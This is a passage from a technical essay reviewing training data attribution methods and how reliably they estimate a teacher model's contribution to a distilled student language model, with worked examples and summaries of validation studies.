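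In larger models, no fixed multiplier can correct the sum of influence estimates for a group of examples, because the right multiplier depends on what the remaining data can still teach. Suppose a parameter *s* represents a skill. Nine examples from a teacher each pull *s* towards 1, and a mild penalty on large parameters pulls it towards 0. Training minimises 9 × ½(1 − *s*)² + ½*s*², which gives *s* = 0.9. The influence function predicts that removing one example would lower *s* by 0.01, close to the true figure of 0.011. Nine such predictions add up to 0.09, but removing all nine examples lowers *s* by 0.9, to 0, and eliminates the skill. The sum is too small because each prediction is for removing one example while the other eight remain, and those eight teach nearly all of the skill on their own.

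*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) analyses a better approximation, the Newton step, which uses the curvature of the remaining data instead of the original curvature. It gives exactly 1.5 and 0.9 in the two examples above because their losses are quadratic. But it needs a new inverse for each removed group, and computing the inverse takes the most computation. Koh and colleagues show that the ordinary formula is least accurate when few remaining examples constrain the parameters in the same way as the removed ones. This would happen if one teacher had supplied all of a student's long reasoning traces. In their experiments with simple classifiers, the formula usually underestimated the effect of removing a group but ranked groups well. They also constructed artificial cases where it gave the wrong sign.

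### Simplifying the curvature

Developers stop training language models before the loss reaches a minimum, so θ̂ isn't the best set of parameters and *H* may have no inverse. Grosse and colleagues therefore replace *H* with the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation that never has negative curvature, and apply damping, which adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction.

With these repairs, the formula approximates the effect of adjusting the finished model's fit to the example, with a penalty for moving far from its current parameters and outputs. It no longer approximates a model retrained without the example. Grosse and colleagues expect this to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits. If a teacher's traces caused such a reorganisation in the student, the calculation could miss much of their effect.

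The other problem is size. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the curvature matrix has 64 quintillion entries. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) makes the calculation manageable by treating each layer of the network separately. The gradient for a layer's weights comes from two much shorter lists: the numbers entering the layer, *a*, and the slopes of the loss with respect to its outputs, *s*. The layer's curvature is an average over many examples of a product built from both lists. K-FAC, the simpler method on which EK-FAC improves, averages each part first:

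*G* ≈ *A* ⊗ *S*, where *A* is the average of *aa*ᵀ and *S* is the average of *ss*ᵀ

The Kronecker product, ⊗, builds a large matrix by multiplying each entry of *A* by the whole of *S*. Its inverse is *A*⁻¹ ⊗ *S*⁻¹, so only the two small matrices need to be inverted. In a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, *G* has 256 trillion entries, but *A* and *S* have only 16 million each. EK-FAC then measures the curvature again along the main directions that *A* and *S* identify, which corrects part of the error.

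The method ignores interactions between layers and most of the relationship between a layer's inputs and its gradients. Grosse and colleagues applied it only to the multilayer perceptron layers, which process each token separately, and not to the attention layers, which carry information between tokens. They still needed a gradient for every training example they considered, so they searched only a fraction of the pretraining data.

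### Compressing the gradients

Storing one gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 32 gigabytes, which rules out keeping one for each of millions of examples. But the influence formula uses gradients only in products with each other, so multiplying every gradient by the same random matrix can shorten each one to a few thousand numbers while roughly preserving those products.

TRAK, the method that Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) introduced in *TRAK*, works in five steps:

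1. Replace the model with a linear approximation around its final parameters. This turns the problem into logistic regression, for which statisticians already have a good attribution formula.
2. Compress the gradients with a random matrix.
3. Score each training example with the logistic-regression formula.
4. Repeat with several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, and average the results.
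5. Shrink every score towards zero and set the smallest to exactly zero.

The fourth step helps with redundancy, because some of the subsets leave out most copies of a repeated example, which reveals the effect of the remaining copies. It also requires extra training runs, although Park and colleagues note that using several checkpoints (saved copies) from one run instead takes less computation. The fifth step is useful for finding the few examples that matter most, but it could delete a real effect if a teacher's contribution is spread thinly over half a million examples.

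Compressing an 8-billion-parameter model's gradients to about 4,000 numbers in the usual way would need a random matrix of 128 terabytes. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, reduce that to about 1 gigabyte with LoGra, which compresses a layer's inputs and output slopes separately before combining them. The investigator stores the compressed gradients in a database once, then searches it for each new question. Building the database still takes about as much computing as one pass of training, which Choe and colleagues say often costs more than $1 million for pretraining data. Compression loses any effect outside the directions it keeps, so LoGra can keep the directions with the most curvature instead of random ones.

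*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) applies a method called TrackStar to an entire pretraining dataset of 365 million examples and 160 billion tokens. TrackStar reduces each gradient to 65,536 numbers and scales it to a length of 1, so that a few examples with very large gradients don't dominate every search. This scaling helps find relevant documents, but it makes the scores unsuitable for measuring a teacher's total contribution. An example whose gradient is ten times as large as another's doesn't score higher for it, so the sum of the scores no longer estimates the effect of removing the examples.

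### Following the training run

All these methods rely mainly on the finished model. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that ordinary influence functions can't account for whether an example appeared at the start or end of training. An alternative is to treat training as a chain of small steps and trace an example's effect through them.

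TracIn is the simplest version. At several checkpoints, it multiplies the example's gradient by the gradient of the behaviour, and it adds up the results. This measures how far each encounter with the example pushed the behaviour at the time, but it leaves out what later training did to that push. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give the fuller formula for leaving example *z* out of step *t*, in a run that ends with parameters θ_T:

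Δ*f* ≈ η_t ∇*f*(θ_T)ᵀ [(I − η_{T−1}*H*_{T−1}) … (I − η_{t+1}*H*_{t+1})] ∇*L*(*z*, θ_t)

Here η is the learning rate at each step, *H* is the curvature at that step, and I is the identity matrix. Leaving *z* out shifts the parameters by η_t∇*L*, and each later step multiplies the shift by one of the brackets. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, every step keeps 90% of the shift, so only 0.5% remains after 50 steps. In a direction with no curvature, the whole shift remains. A teacher's early data can therefore have a lasting effect on some of the student's abilities while later training erases its effect on others.

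The full formula requires the model's state at every training step, which is too much to store for a large model. SOURCE, which Bae and colleagues propose, divides the run into segments and treats the gradients and curvature within each one as statistically constant. They needed only six checkpoints in their experiments. The method misses changes within a segment, so the boundaries should fall where training changed, such as between mid-training and supervised fine-tuning.

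*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the approximation by calculating the exact derivative through the entire training run with an algorithm called REPLAY. When REPLAY needs an intermediate state that wasn't saved, it restarts from the nearest earlier checkpoint and repeats the training steps from there, as *GUILD* (2026) describes. One replay takes about as much compute as the original training and gives the score of every training example for one chosen behaviour.

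Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that the chosen behaviour can be any weighted combination of simpler ones, so a single replay is enough to estimate a teacher's effect on the average loss over a 300-question benchmark. Finding the effect on each question separately would take 300 replays. They reduce that number by replaying a few well-chosen combinations and approximately reconstructing the rest.

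An exact derivative still doesn't give an exact prediction for a large removal. The derivative in the four-number example was exact, and it predicted 2.75 when the answer was 1.5. Ilyas and Engstrom report nearly perfect predictions, but for removing a random 1% of the data. Their method also needs training to be smooth, meaning that slightly reweighting the data produces a predictably different model. Many standard training routines aren't smooth, and *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) gets round this by modifying them. If a developer trained the student with a routine that isn't smooth, an investigator may have to analyse a modified run that produces a slightly different student.

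MAGIC also fixes every random choice, such as the order of the examples, so it predicts how this particular student would have turned out. Most other methods predict the average over many possible runs. A court might care about the particular model that a company sold, while a government might care about what developers can generally achieve. Averaging MAGIC's results over several seeds gives the average over runs, but requires training and replaying the model for each seed.

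The formula should match the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Many methods assume plain gradient descent, as in the equation above, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each parameter's step separately. Deng and colleagues derive a version for AdamW, and it agreed better with retraining in all four of their settings. They also found that errors grow with the learning rate and with the number of steps after the example appears. The effect of a teacher's outputs is therefore harder to estimate when they are used early, for instance in mid-training, than when they are used near the end.

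### Learning from many retrained models

Datamodels estimate the effect of each training example without using gradients. An investigator trains many models on random subsets of the data, records each model's behaviour, and fits a regression that predicts that behaviour based on which examples the subset included. Each example's coefficient is its estimated contribution. Park and colleagues treat this as close to the best possible method for predicting the effect of a new subset, but it can take tens or even hundreds of thousands of training runs.

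The cost falls dramatically if the regression has one variable for each teacher instead of one for each example. Two teachers have only four combinations. In the earlier example, the student scored 40 with neither teacher, 70 with A, 68 with B and 72 with both. The best additive fit to those scores is

score = 46.5 + 17 (if A is present) + 15 (if B is present)

The coefficients are the same as the two teachers' Shapley values. But the equation predicts 78.5 for the student with both teachers, 6.5 points too high, and misses each of the other scores by the same amount. Adding a term for the overlap fixes this:

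score = 40 + 30 (if A) + 28 (if B) − 26 (if both)

Gradient-based methods have no overlap term when they add up scores for single examples. Each additional teacher doubles the number of combinations, so ten teachers would have 1,024. An investigator could instead train on a sample of the combinations and include overlap terms only for pairs of teachers that seem likely to teach the same things.

### Sampling nearby models

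Bayesian influence functions avoid inverting the curvature matrix altogether. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, start from the trained model and make many slightly different copies by continuing to train it with random noise added and a pull back towards its original parameters. They measure each copy's loss on the training example and its behaviour on the query. If copies that fit the example better also tend to behave better, the example probably contributed to the behaviour. The score is

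BIF(*z*, *f*) = −Cov(*L*(*z*, θ), *f*(θ))

where Cov is the covariance across the copies. With the four numbers and no pull back, the formula gives a score of 1.5 for the 10, so removing it should lower the guess by 1.5, exactly as the ordinary influence function predicts. In a large model the two can differ, because the copies also respond to features of the loss that a single curvature matrix can't describe.

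The method works with any type of layer, including the attention layers that EK-FAC leaves out. But every copy has to process all the training examples and queries, so Kreer and colleagues recommend it for a small number of queries or for scoring individual tokens, and consider EK-FAC more efficient for large numbers of queries. The definition of the score also includes the amount of noise and the strength of the pull, and there is no established rule for choosing them.

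### Several stages of training

Suppose a developer includes a teacher's text in a student's pretraining or mid-training data, then fine-tunes the student on other data. An ordinary influence function treats the final parameters as the best fit to both datasets, but fine-tuning may have moved them away from the best fit to the first.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, use two inverse Hessians, one for each stage. Leaving out a constant factor, the influence of a pretraining example *z* on a behaviour *f* of the fine-tuned model is

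∇*f*(θ_ft)ᵀ (*H*_ft + αI)⁻¹ *H*_pt⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ_pt)

The subscripts stand for pretraining (pt) and fine-tuning (ft). Reading from the right, the formula starts with the example's gradient at the pretrained parameters. The first inverse converts that gradient into a shift in the parameters, and the second determines how much of the shift remains after fine-tuning. The derivation assumes that fine-tuning kept the parameters close to their starting point through a penalty of strength α. Bao and colleagues add this penalty afterwards, since the developer didn't train with it, and the assumption becomes harder to defend as fine-tuning gets longer.

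SOURCE can give each training stage its own segment, and MAGIC can in principle differentiate through all the stages if each is smooth. Reinforcement learning is harder because a calculation that follows the recorded run reuses the student's recorded attempts. It therefore estimates what Rege calls replay and leaves out whatever teacher A contributed by helping the student produce those attempts.

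### Adding up influence by teacher

To estimate a teacher's contribution, an investigator has to combine the scores of all its examples. The calculation is simple, but several choices along the way can change the result:

1. **Tag every training example** with its teacher, the stage at which it entered, and what the teacher did. An example may need more than one tag, as when QwQ-32B wrote a program and GPT-4.1 wrote the tests that decided whether to keep it. If a teacher rewrote a web page and the original would have taken its place, the relevant quantity is the score of the rewritten page minus that of the original.
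2. **Choose a behaviour that changes smoothly with the parameters.** A benchmark score doesn't, because each answer is simply right or wrong. The usual replacement is the log-probability of a correct solution. If teacher A wrote those solutions, the measure will reward the student for sounding like A, so it's safer to use verified solutions from several sources and compare the results.
3. **Score all the examples, or a random sample from each teacher.** A list of the most influential examples is no use here, because it leaves out the many small effects and usually the negative ones. The scores should keep their sign and size, which rules out TrackStar's scaling to unit length.
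4. **Add the scores for each teacher.** If τ(*z*) is the predicted fall in the behaviour when *z* is removed, then A's predicted contribution is Σ τ(*z*) over all of A's examples. With a sample, multiply the average score by the number of A's examples.
5. **Retrain without some of the data** and compare the actual changes with the predictions.

In an invented example, A supplied 500,000 examples with an average score of 0.00000004, and B supplied 300,000 with an average of 0.00000005. A's total is 0.020 and B's is 0.015, so A contributed more overall even though its examples contributed less on average. If the investigator scored only 10,000 of A's examples, and their scores had a standard deviation ten times the average, the standard error of A's total would be 10%, or 0.002. Real samples could be less reliable. Grosse and colleagues found that a few examples have very large influences,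 and a random sample can easily miss them.

Koh and colleagues set a precedent for this approach by adding up the influence of each crowdworker's examples in a dataset of sentences written on request. The number of examples a worker supplied did not predict that worker's influence, and workers who improved the model's performance on some genres of writing lowered it on others.

Some methods adjust the total for the size of each source. *Traceprop* (2026), which works with tabular data such as loan applications, adds the absolute values of the highest scores and divides by the source's share of the data. The result measures how much a source matters for its size, but it can't show that a source did harm because the method discards the signs. It's a poor substitute for the plain sum for estimating what would happen without a teacher.

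The retraining in the fifth step should resemble the removal of A's data. Removing a random 1% of all the data tests the method where it works best, whereas removing A's data takes away a large group of similar examples. A better test is to remove 10%, 25% and then 50% of A's data. If the predicted falls in log-probability were 0.002, 0.005 and 0.010 but the actual falls were 0.002, 0.006 and 0.016, the error would be growing with the size of the removal, and the estimate of 0.020 for removing all of A's data would be too low. The retrained models also show how many benchmark points correspond to a given change in log-probability. Each pair of runs should use the same seeds and data order where possible, so that chance differences don't hide a small effect.

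If the budget allows, retraining without any of A's data would be more direct and would measure A's total contribution without approximation. Attribution would still show which of A's examples were responsible, and could help estimate the contributions of other teachers when there is no budget to retrain without each one.

One can include a substitute teacher in the estimate by adding its examples with positive weight while removing A's. The errors in the two estimates may not cancel, because a method that underestimates the effect of removing a group will tend to overestimate the effect of adding one, as Koh and colleagues note.

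The investigator should also choose the method, the behaviour and the test removals before seeing any results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method supports the claim they want to make.

### The access it needs

Almost every method requires the student's parameters, because API replies alone don't provide gradients. The investigator also needs the training examples themselves, with reliable records of their sources. The remaining requirements vary:

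| Method | Models or checkpoints | Other requirements | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Final model | A gradient for each example scored | Interactions between layers, and often the attention layers |
| TRAK | Several models or checkpoints | Space for compressed gradients | Some gradient information and small scores |
| LoGra | Final model | Space for compressed gradients | Some gradient information |
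| TrackStar | Final model | Optimiser statistics, space for compressed gradients | The size of each example's pull |
| TracIn | Several checkpoints | Learning rates | The effect of later training on earlier lessons |
| SOURCE | About six checkpoints | Learning rates and stage boundaries | Changes within a segment |
| MAGIC | Enough to rebuild every step | Training code, exact data order, smooth training | Cheap answers for many separate behaviours |
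| Datamodels | Many retrained models | Training code and a great deal of computing | Interactions, unless the regression includes them |
| Bayesian influence | Final model | Many noisy copies of it | Precision, because of sampling error |

The Olmo team published enough for outsiders to try most of these methods on Olmo 3. For a closed model, only the developer has the necessary material. A provider such as Anthropic may have complete logs of its own model's outputs, but it can't calculate their influence on a competitor's student model without that student's parameters and training records.

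## How reliable attribution estimates are for large language models

With Olmo 3's parameters and training data, an investigator could run several of these methods and estimate each teacher's contribution. Researchers check such estimates against independent evidence, such as how a retrained model behaves. Some methods do well on small models and small changes to the data. Results for language models with billions of parameters are mixed at best, and the tests so far show little about what happens when all of a teacher's data is removed.

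### How researchers grade a method

The most common grade is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced along with TRAK. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, set out the calculation:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all the same size.
2. Retrain the model on each subset several times with different seeds, and average its behaviour on a test question.
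3. Use the attribution scores to predict that behaviour for each subset, usually by adding up the scores of the examples in it.
4. Rank the subsets by predicted and by actual behaviour, calculate the correlation between the two rankings, and average it over many test questions.

A score of 1 means the predicted order is always right, and a score near 0 means it is no better than chance.

Because the LDS depends only on order, a method can get a perfect score and still badly misjudge the size of effects. In the earlier example, nine of a teacher's examples raised a skill *s* to 0.9. If a subset keeps *k* of the nine and the penalty stays the same, *s* is *k*/(*k* + 1), which is 0.83 for five examples and 0.8 for four. The influence function predicts a drop of 0.01 for each missing example, so it ranks the subsets correctly and earns an LDS of 1. But it predicts a drop of 0.09 for removing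 all nine, a tenth of the true drop.

Random subsets of the training data also poorly approximate training without the teacher's outputs. A random half of Olmo 3 Think's fine-tuning data would almost always contain between 49.8% and 50.2% of the 753,000 OpenThoughts3 examples, so no such subset would come close to excluding them all.

Planting facts is a test that takes less compute. Researchers invent a fact, write documents that state it, fine-tune a model on them, and check whether the attribution method can find those documents when the model answers a question about the fact. Only those documents could have taught the model the fact, so researchers know which ones the method should find. The usual measure is recall. If 50 documents state the fact, recall is the fraction of them that rank among the 50 highest-scoring documents. But a method could find all 50 and still give them scores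 ten times too small. Invented facts also differ from much of what a student model learns from a teacher, such as the habit of checking its work, which can't be traced to a short list of documents.

Other researchers delete the training examples that an attribution method scores highest, retrain the model, and measure how far performance falls. This is closer to the question of how much a model owes to a teacher's outputs, but it tests only the top of the ranking. It can also make an accurate method look wrong. If the method correctly finds 20 of the 50 documents that state a fact, the model may still learn the fact from the other 30 after those 20 are deleted.

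Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, avoid most of the retraining with a "tail-patch" score. They give the finished model one more training step on the top-ranked examples and measure how much the probability of its output changes. They checked the score by retraining a small GPT-2-style model without up to 0.6% of its data, for four test passages. The method with the best tail-patch score for larger groups of examples also found the examples whose removal hurt performance most. This is weak evidence that the score can replace retraining. The score may also be unreliable for distillation, because an extra step measures how much the finished model can still learn from an example, which may be very little if the model already learned it thoroughly.

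*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution should be judged by how useful it is for pretraining decisions. It accepts that the examples that most influenced a model in the past aren't necessarily the best ones to train it on next. This standard makes sense for a developer choosing data, but it doesn't help measure what a past teacher contributed.

### Chance variation between training runs

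Two models trained on the same subset behave differently, and this noise lowers the LDS even if the attribution scores are perfect. Let λ be the variance between runs on the same data, divided by the variance that comes from changing the subset. With *R* runs per subset,

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/*R*)

Vary and colleagues estimate λ, the ratio of the variance caused by randomness in training to the variance caused by the choice of training data. It is 3.43 for a small image classifier, 0.39 for GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia text and 0.19 for BERT, an older language model, on a classification task. For the image classifier, a perfect attribution method would have an LDS of only about 0.47 with one training run per subset and 0.77 with five. For GPT-2, the highest possible scores are 0.85 and 0.96. A low LDS in an older paper may therefore reflect the number of retraining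 runs as much as the method.

Vary and colleagues estimated the noise from as few as two runs per subset and corrected for it, reproducing the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings. In one of their tests, another correction made 32 subsets as informative as 96. Even so, two runs on each of 32 subsets require retraining 64 models, which is easy for GPT-2 but infeasible for Olmo 3's 32B Think.

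Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) propose a framework that accounts for this variation. As Kreer and colleagues describe it, its aim is to predict how removing data changes the whole distribution of models that training could produce, not just the average. Suppose every student trained with teacher A's data scores about 72, while half of those trained without it score 72 and the other half score 60. Removing A's data lowers the average by 6 points, but it does so by lowering half the scores by about 12 points and leaving the rest unchanged. A method that predicts only the average would miss that A's data prevents the low-scoring runs.

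Noise is a smaller problem when estimating a whole teacher's contribution than a single example's, because removing half a million examples usually changes the student far more than removing one. Noise still matters when two teachers' contributions are close.

### Where the estimates work

The most direct evidence that attribution estimates are reliable comes from tests of very small changes to training. Deng and colleagues removed one example from one training step, repeated the later steps, and compared the change in the model with their prediction. With GPT-2, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.73 and 0.84, depending on the learning rate. With Llama 3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, it was 0.28 at the highest learning rate and 0.67 at a rate one-twelfth as large. These correlations are respectable for such small effects, but developers choose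 the learning rate to produce a good student model, so they may not use the rates at which attribution is most accurate.

Kreer and colleagues tested their Bayesian method, which samples slightly altered copies of a model, by retraining an image classifier with about 2 million parameters. The method's LDS matched that of EK-FAC, the best of the established methods they tried, and was slightly higher when the dataset was small. Both methods clearly beat TRAK. On Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, the Bayesian method did worse than EK-FAC, according to Kreer and colleagues because copies of a language model are difficult to sample.

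They also ran the method on language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Retraining those models would have taken too much computation, so they compared only the computing resources each method used. On the largest models, the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC. The accuracy results therefore come from models hundreds of times smaller than those used to measure this speedup. In their conference slides, Kreer and colleagues list the method's current limits as roughly 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens. Olmo 3 Think has 32 billion parameters, and 50 million tokens is 0.25% of its fine-tuning data.

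In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to their 52-billion-parameter model. The largest model previously studied with influence functions was an image model with 300 million parameters. Their estimates were competitive with those from iterative methods that require much more computation, which is good evidence that the shortcuts needed for a large model don't ruin the calculation. But both approaches approximate the same formula, so we can't tell from their agreement whether the formula predicts the result of retraining.

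Influence functions may not reliably estimate how a student model would behave if it were retrained without its teacher's outputs. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) reports that Juhan Bae and others found in 2022 that influence functions agreed less well with ordinary retraining than with a version that penalises departures from the original model's predictions. A student trained without the teacher's outputs could depart far from those predictions.

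Some evidence comes from language models retrained without groups of sentences. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used 270 retrained models, each with 67 million parameters, to study how models learn a grammatical construction from sentences that don't contain it. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for 15 grammatical phenomena, removing the most influential of these indirect sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. The attribution scores had therefore identified sentences that affected accuracy and that a search for the construction would have missed.

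*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* cites a 2025 finding by Khaddaj and others that training data tends to affect small and large models in correlated ways, which is one reason to expect such results to carry over to larger models. The correlation is probably not perfect, since Grosse and colleagues found that the influential examples for larger models share fewer words with the question than those for smaller models.

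### When many documents teach the same thing

Sindlinger and colleagues ran a larger test. They trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, once with all the data and once without the sentences that had a given property, such as containing a grammatical construction or a fact. They kept only the test items that the full model got right and the other model got wrong, which is good evidence that the missing sentences caused the errors. Then they checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the property.

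Results varied widely by property. For the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, the best attribution method reached 86% on phrases such as "there are few cars" but only 30% on reflexive pronouns such as "himself". BM25, a standard search formula that only matches words, scored 100% on the pronouns. For facts, the best attribution result was 35%, falling to 26% for a model trained on Wikipedia.

In the large majority of their comparisons, Sindlinger and colleagues found that sentences with the property scored higher on average than the rest of the data. An estimate of a teacher's contribution depends on such averages, so it may get the direction right even if its list of top examples is poor. But the researchers scaled every gradient to the same length and trained each model with only one seed, so the result does not indicate the size of a contribution.

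Removing what a model has learned is also hard. For facts with enough support in the Wikipedia data, the full model answered 20.5% correctly, and accuracy fell by only 3.2 points after the researchers removed the supporting sentences. Two-thirds of the top-scoring sentences mentioned just one of the two things that a fact connects, for example Paris but not France. Some of those sentences probably helped the model learn the facts, so counting only supporting sentences as hits slightly underrates the methods.

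Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, varied how many times each fact was repeated in the training data. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 50 invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. Each fact appeared in 1 to 50 differently worded documents. As repetition increased over this range, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. No other gradient method exceeded 0.35. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test question reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero. In a second task, learning rules for sorting objects, no gradient method exceeded 0.32.

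Redundancy explains part of this decline, because a faithful leave-one-out score for each of the 50 documents would be close to zero, and small errors would then decide the ranking. Yu and colleagues found another cause that they could fix. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and the standard score averages them with everything else. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, makes matters worse. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, then

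gradient of cross-entropy = (1 − *p*) × gradient of negative log-odds

where the negative log-odds is −log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. Once the model predicts the key token with 99% confidence, its cross-entropy gradient is only a hundredth of its log-odds gradient. The token that carries the fact nearly vanishes from the score because the model has learned it so well.

One way to improve attribution estimates is to use the log-odds gradient and average only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one setting with 50 documents per fact and added distractors, a simple gradient method had a recall of 0.01. Keeping only the top ten tokens raised recall to 0.30, using the log-odds gradient raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across six methods, using both changes added between 35 and 72 percentage points on average.

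Changing the loss also helped on an existing benchmark of real facts, where Yu and colleagues deleted the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. At the largest deletion, this change increased the drop in accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK. Making both changes increased the drop from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC.

Using a different loss and discarding most of the tokens makes attribution a much better search tool, but not a better measure of a teacher's total contribution. The influence formula uses the gradient of the cross-entropy loss because the developer trained the model with that loss. After these changes, the sum of the scores no longer predicts the effect of removing the documents.

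### Tests on fine-tuned models

The best-known negative result comes from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B on small datasets and tested three influence methods that need relatively little computation. In one task, they mixed 20 harmful examples with harmless ones and checked whether the training example ranked as most influential on a harmful reply was one of the 20. On Llama, the methods were right at least 92% of the time when half of the examples were harmful. Accuracy fell to between 29% and 53% when 25% were harmful, and to between 0.1% and 7.3% when 8% were, which is no better than picking at random. A method that simply compares the model's internal states on the reply and the training example stayed above 97%.

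Results on two other tasks were also poor in most settings, but there was an exception. When the researchers asked which arithmetic examples were of the same type as a test problem, the influence methods scored 98% or 99% on Llama. Li and colleagues offer three reasons for the failures:

- **Approximation.** With damping, the inverse of a large model's curvature matrix becomes almost a plain multiple of the identity matrix. The expensive curvature correction then changes very little, which would explain why methods with and without it often performed alike.
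- **Convergence.** The formula assumes that training has settled at a minimum. During fine-tuning, the accuracy of the influence methods jumped around from checkpoint to checkpoint.
- **Parameters and behaviour.** Fine-tuning on harmful data and on harmless data moved Llama's parameters the same distance, 0.13. Harmful data raised the success rate of attacks by about 91 percentage points, and harmless data by 0.24.

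The third reason is weaker than it looks. An influence function also depends on the direction in which the parameters move, so two movements of equal length can have very different predicted effects. The test also assumes that the most influential examples are of the same kind as the output, which is plausible for harmful replies, but it doesn't measure the effect of removing those examples. Li and colleagues also did not include EK-FAC, which did better than most other gradient methods in later tests.

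Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used EK-FAC to score the fine-tuning data of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters for its influence on whether the model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They selected the 2.5% of examples with the most positive scores ("helpful") and the 2.5% with the most negative ("harmful"). They then retrained the models after deleting each group, doubling its weight, or rewriting its responses, and compared the results with those from making the same changes to random examples.

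Deleting or doubling the examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and other weights showed no steady pattern. Rewriting the responses worked much better. Rewriting them as refusals made the model decline more often, and rewriting them as answers made it decline less often. Both effects were larger than with random examples.

Repeating the experiment for refusing dangerous requests produced a similar pattern. These are the results for OLMo2-7B on HarmBench, one of the ten safety tests. Higher scores are better, and the unmodified model scored 0.841.

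| Change to the selected examples | "Helpful" | "Harmful" | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double their weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite the responses to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite the responses to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Deleting the "helpful" examples should have lowered the score and deleting the "harmful" ones should have raised it, but both deletions gave the same result. Doubling the weight of either group moved the score in the wrong direction. Deleting random examples had at least as large an effect, so most of these differences may be noise. The true effect of deleting 2.5% of the data could be tiny because the other 97.5% trains the same behaviour.

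Rewriting a response differs from removing the example because the new response teaches the student something new. Luo and colleagues have good evidence that influence scores identify examples where changing the response will matter. For distillation, that could help predict where swapping one teacher's responses for another's would make a difference. It doesn't show how much the student would lose if it had never trained on those examples; the deletion results bear on that.

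### Agreement between methods

Attribution methods usually give different answers, so an investigator can seldom use agreement between them as a reason to trust an estimate without retraining. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth compare 12 methods on five tasks and seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, text similarity as measured by a separate model, and shared words.

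One test measures how often one method's scores correctly predict which of two training examples another method will rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods in the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only between shared words and text similarity. The pattern was much the same for every model.

Schoenegger and Roth measured agreement between methods, not accuracy. Two gradient methods can agree because they make the same mistake. Methods from different families can disagree without either being useless, since a text-similarity score does not estimate what retraining would do. But if an investigator reports one method's ranking as *the* influence of the training data, there is a good chance that a method from another family would produce a very different ranking.

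A method that works well on one task may not be the best for another. Comparing internal states was nearly perfect in most of Li and colleagues' tests but weak in all of Yu and colleagues' tests. TrackStar was the best attribution method for facts in Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments. When Berdoz and colleagues used a simplified version on Wikipedia text, the ten examples it ranked highest changed the probability of the output by 8.9%, compared with 8.8% for ten random examples and 57% for examples selected by BM25. Investigators therefore have to validate a method on the kind of student model and question they are studying.

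### What changes with distilled data

Attribution is particularly hard for a student's distilled data because much of the data overlaps, so each example tends to get a low score. The reasoning traces from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 in Olmo 3 Think's fine-tuning data probably overlap in this way. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* lists redundancy among the limits of influence functions, which may miss an effect that appears only when a whole group of sentences is removed. A low total score for a teacher is therefore weak evidence that the teacher contributed little.

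Distilled datasets are also large, so small systematic errors in the scores add up. In the last section's invented example, teacher A's 500,000 examples had a total score of 0.020. Random errors would mostly cancel out over that many examples. But if the method underestimated every score by 0.00000002, A's total would be too low by 0.010, and extra sampling would not reveal the error.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, try to correct the total for similarity between examples. The ordinary method adds up the shifts in the parameters that each example causes and assumes that the behaviour changes in a straight line as the parameters move. Heo and colleagues add a term for the curvature of the behaviour:

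Δ*f* ≈ ∇*f*ᵀδ + ½ δᵀ*H*_f δ

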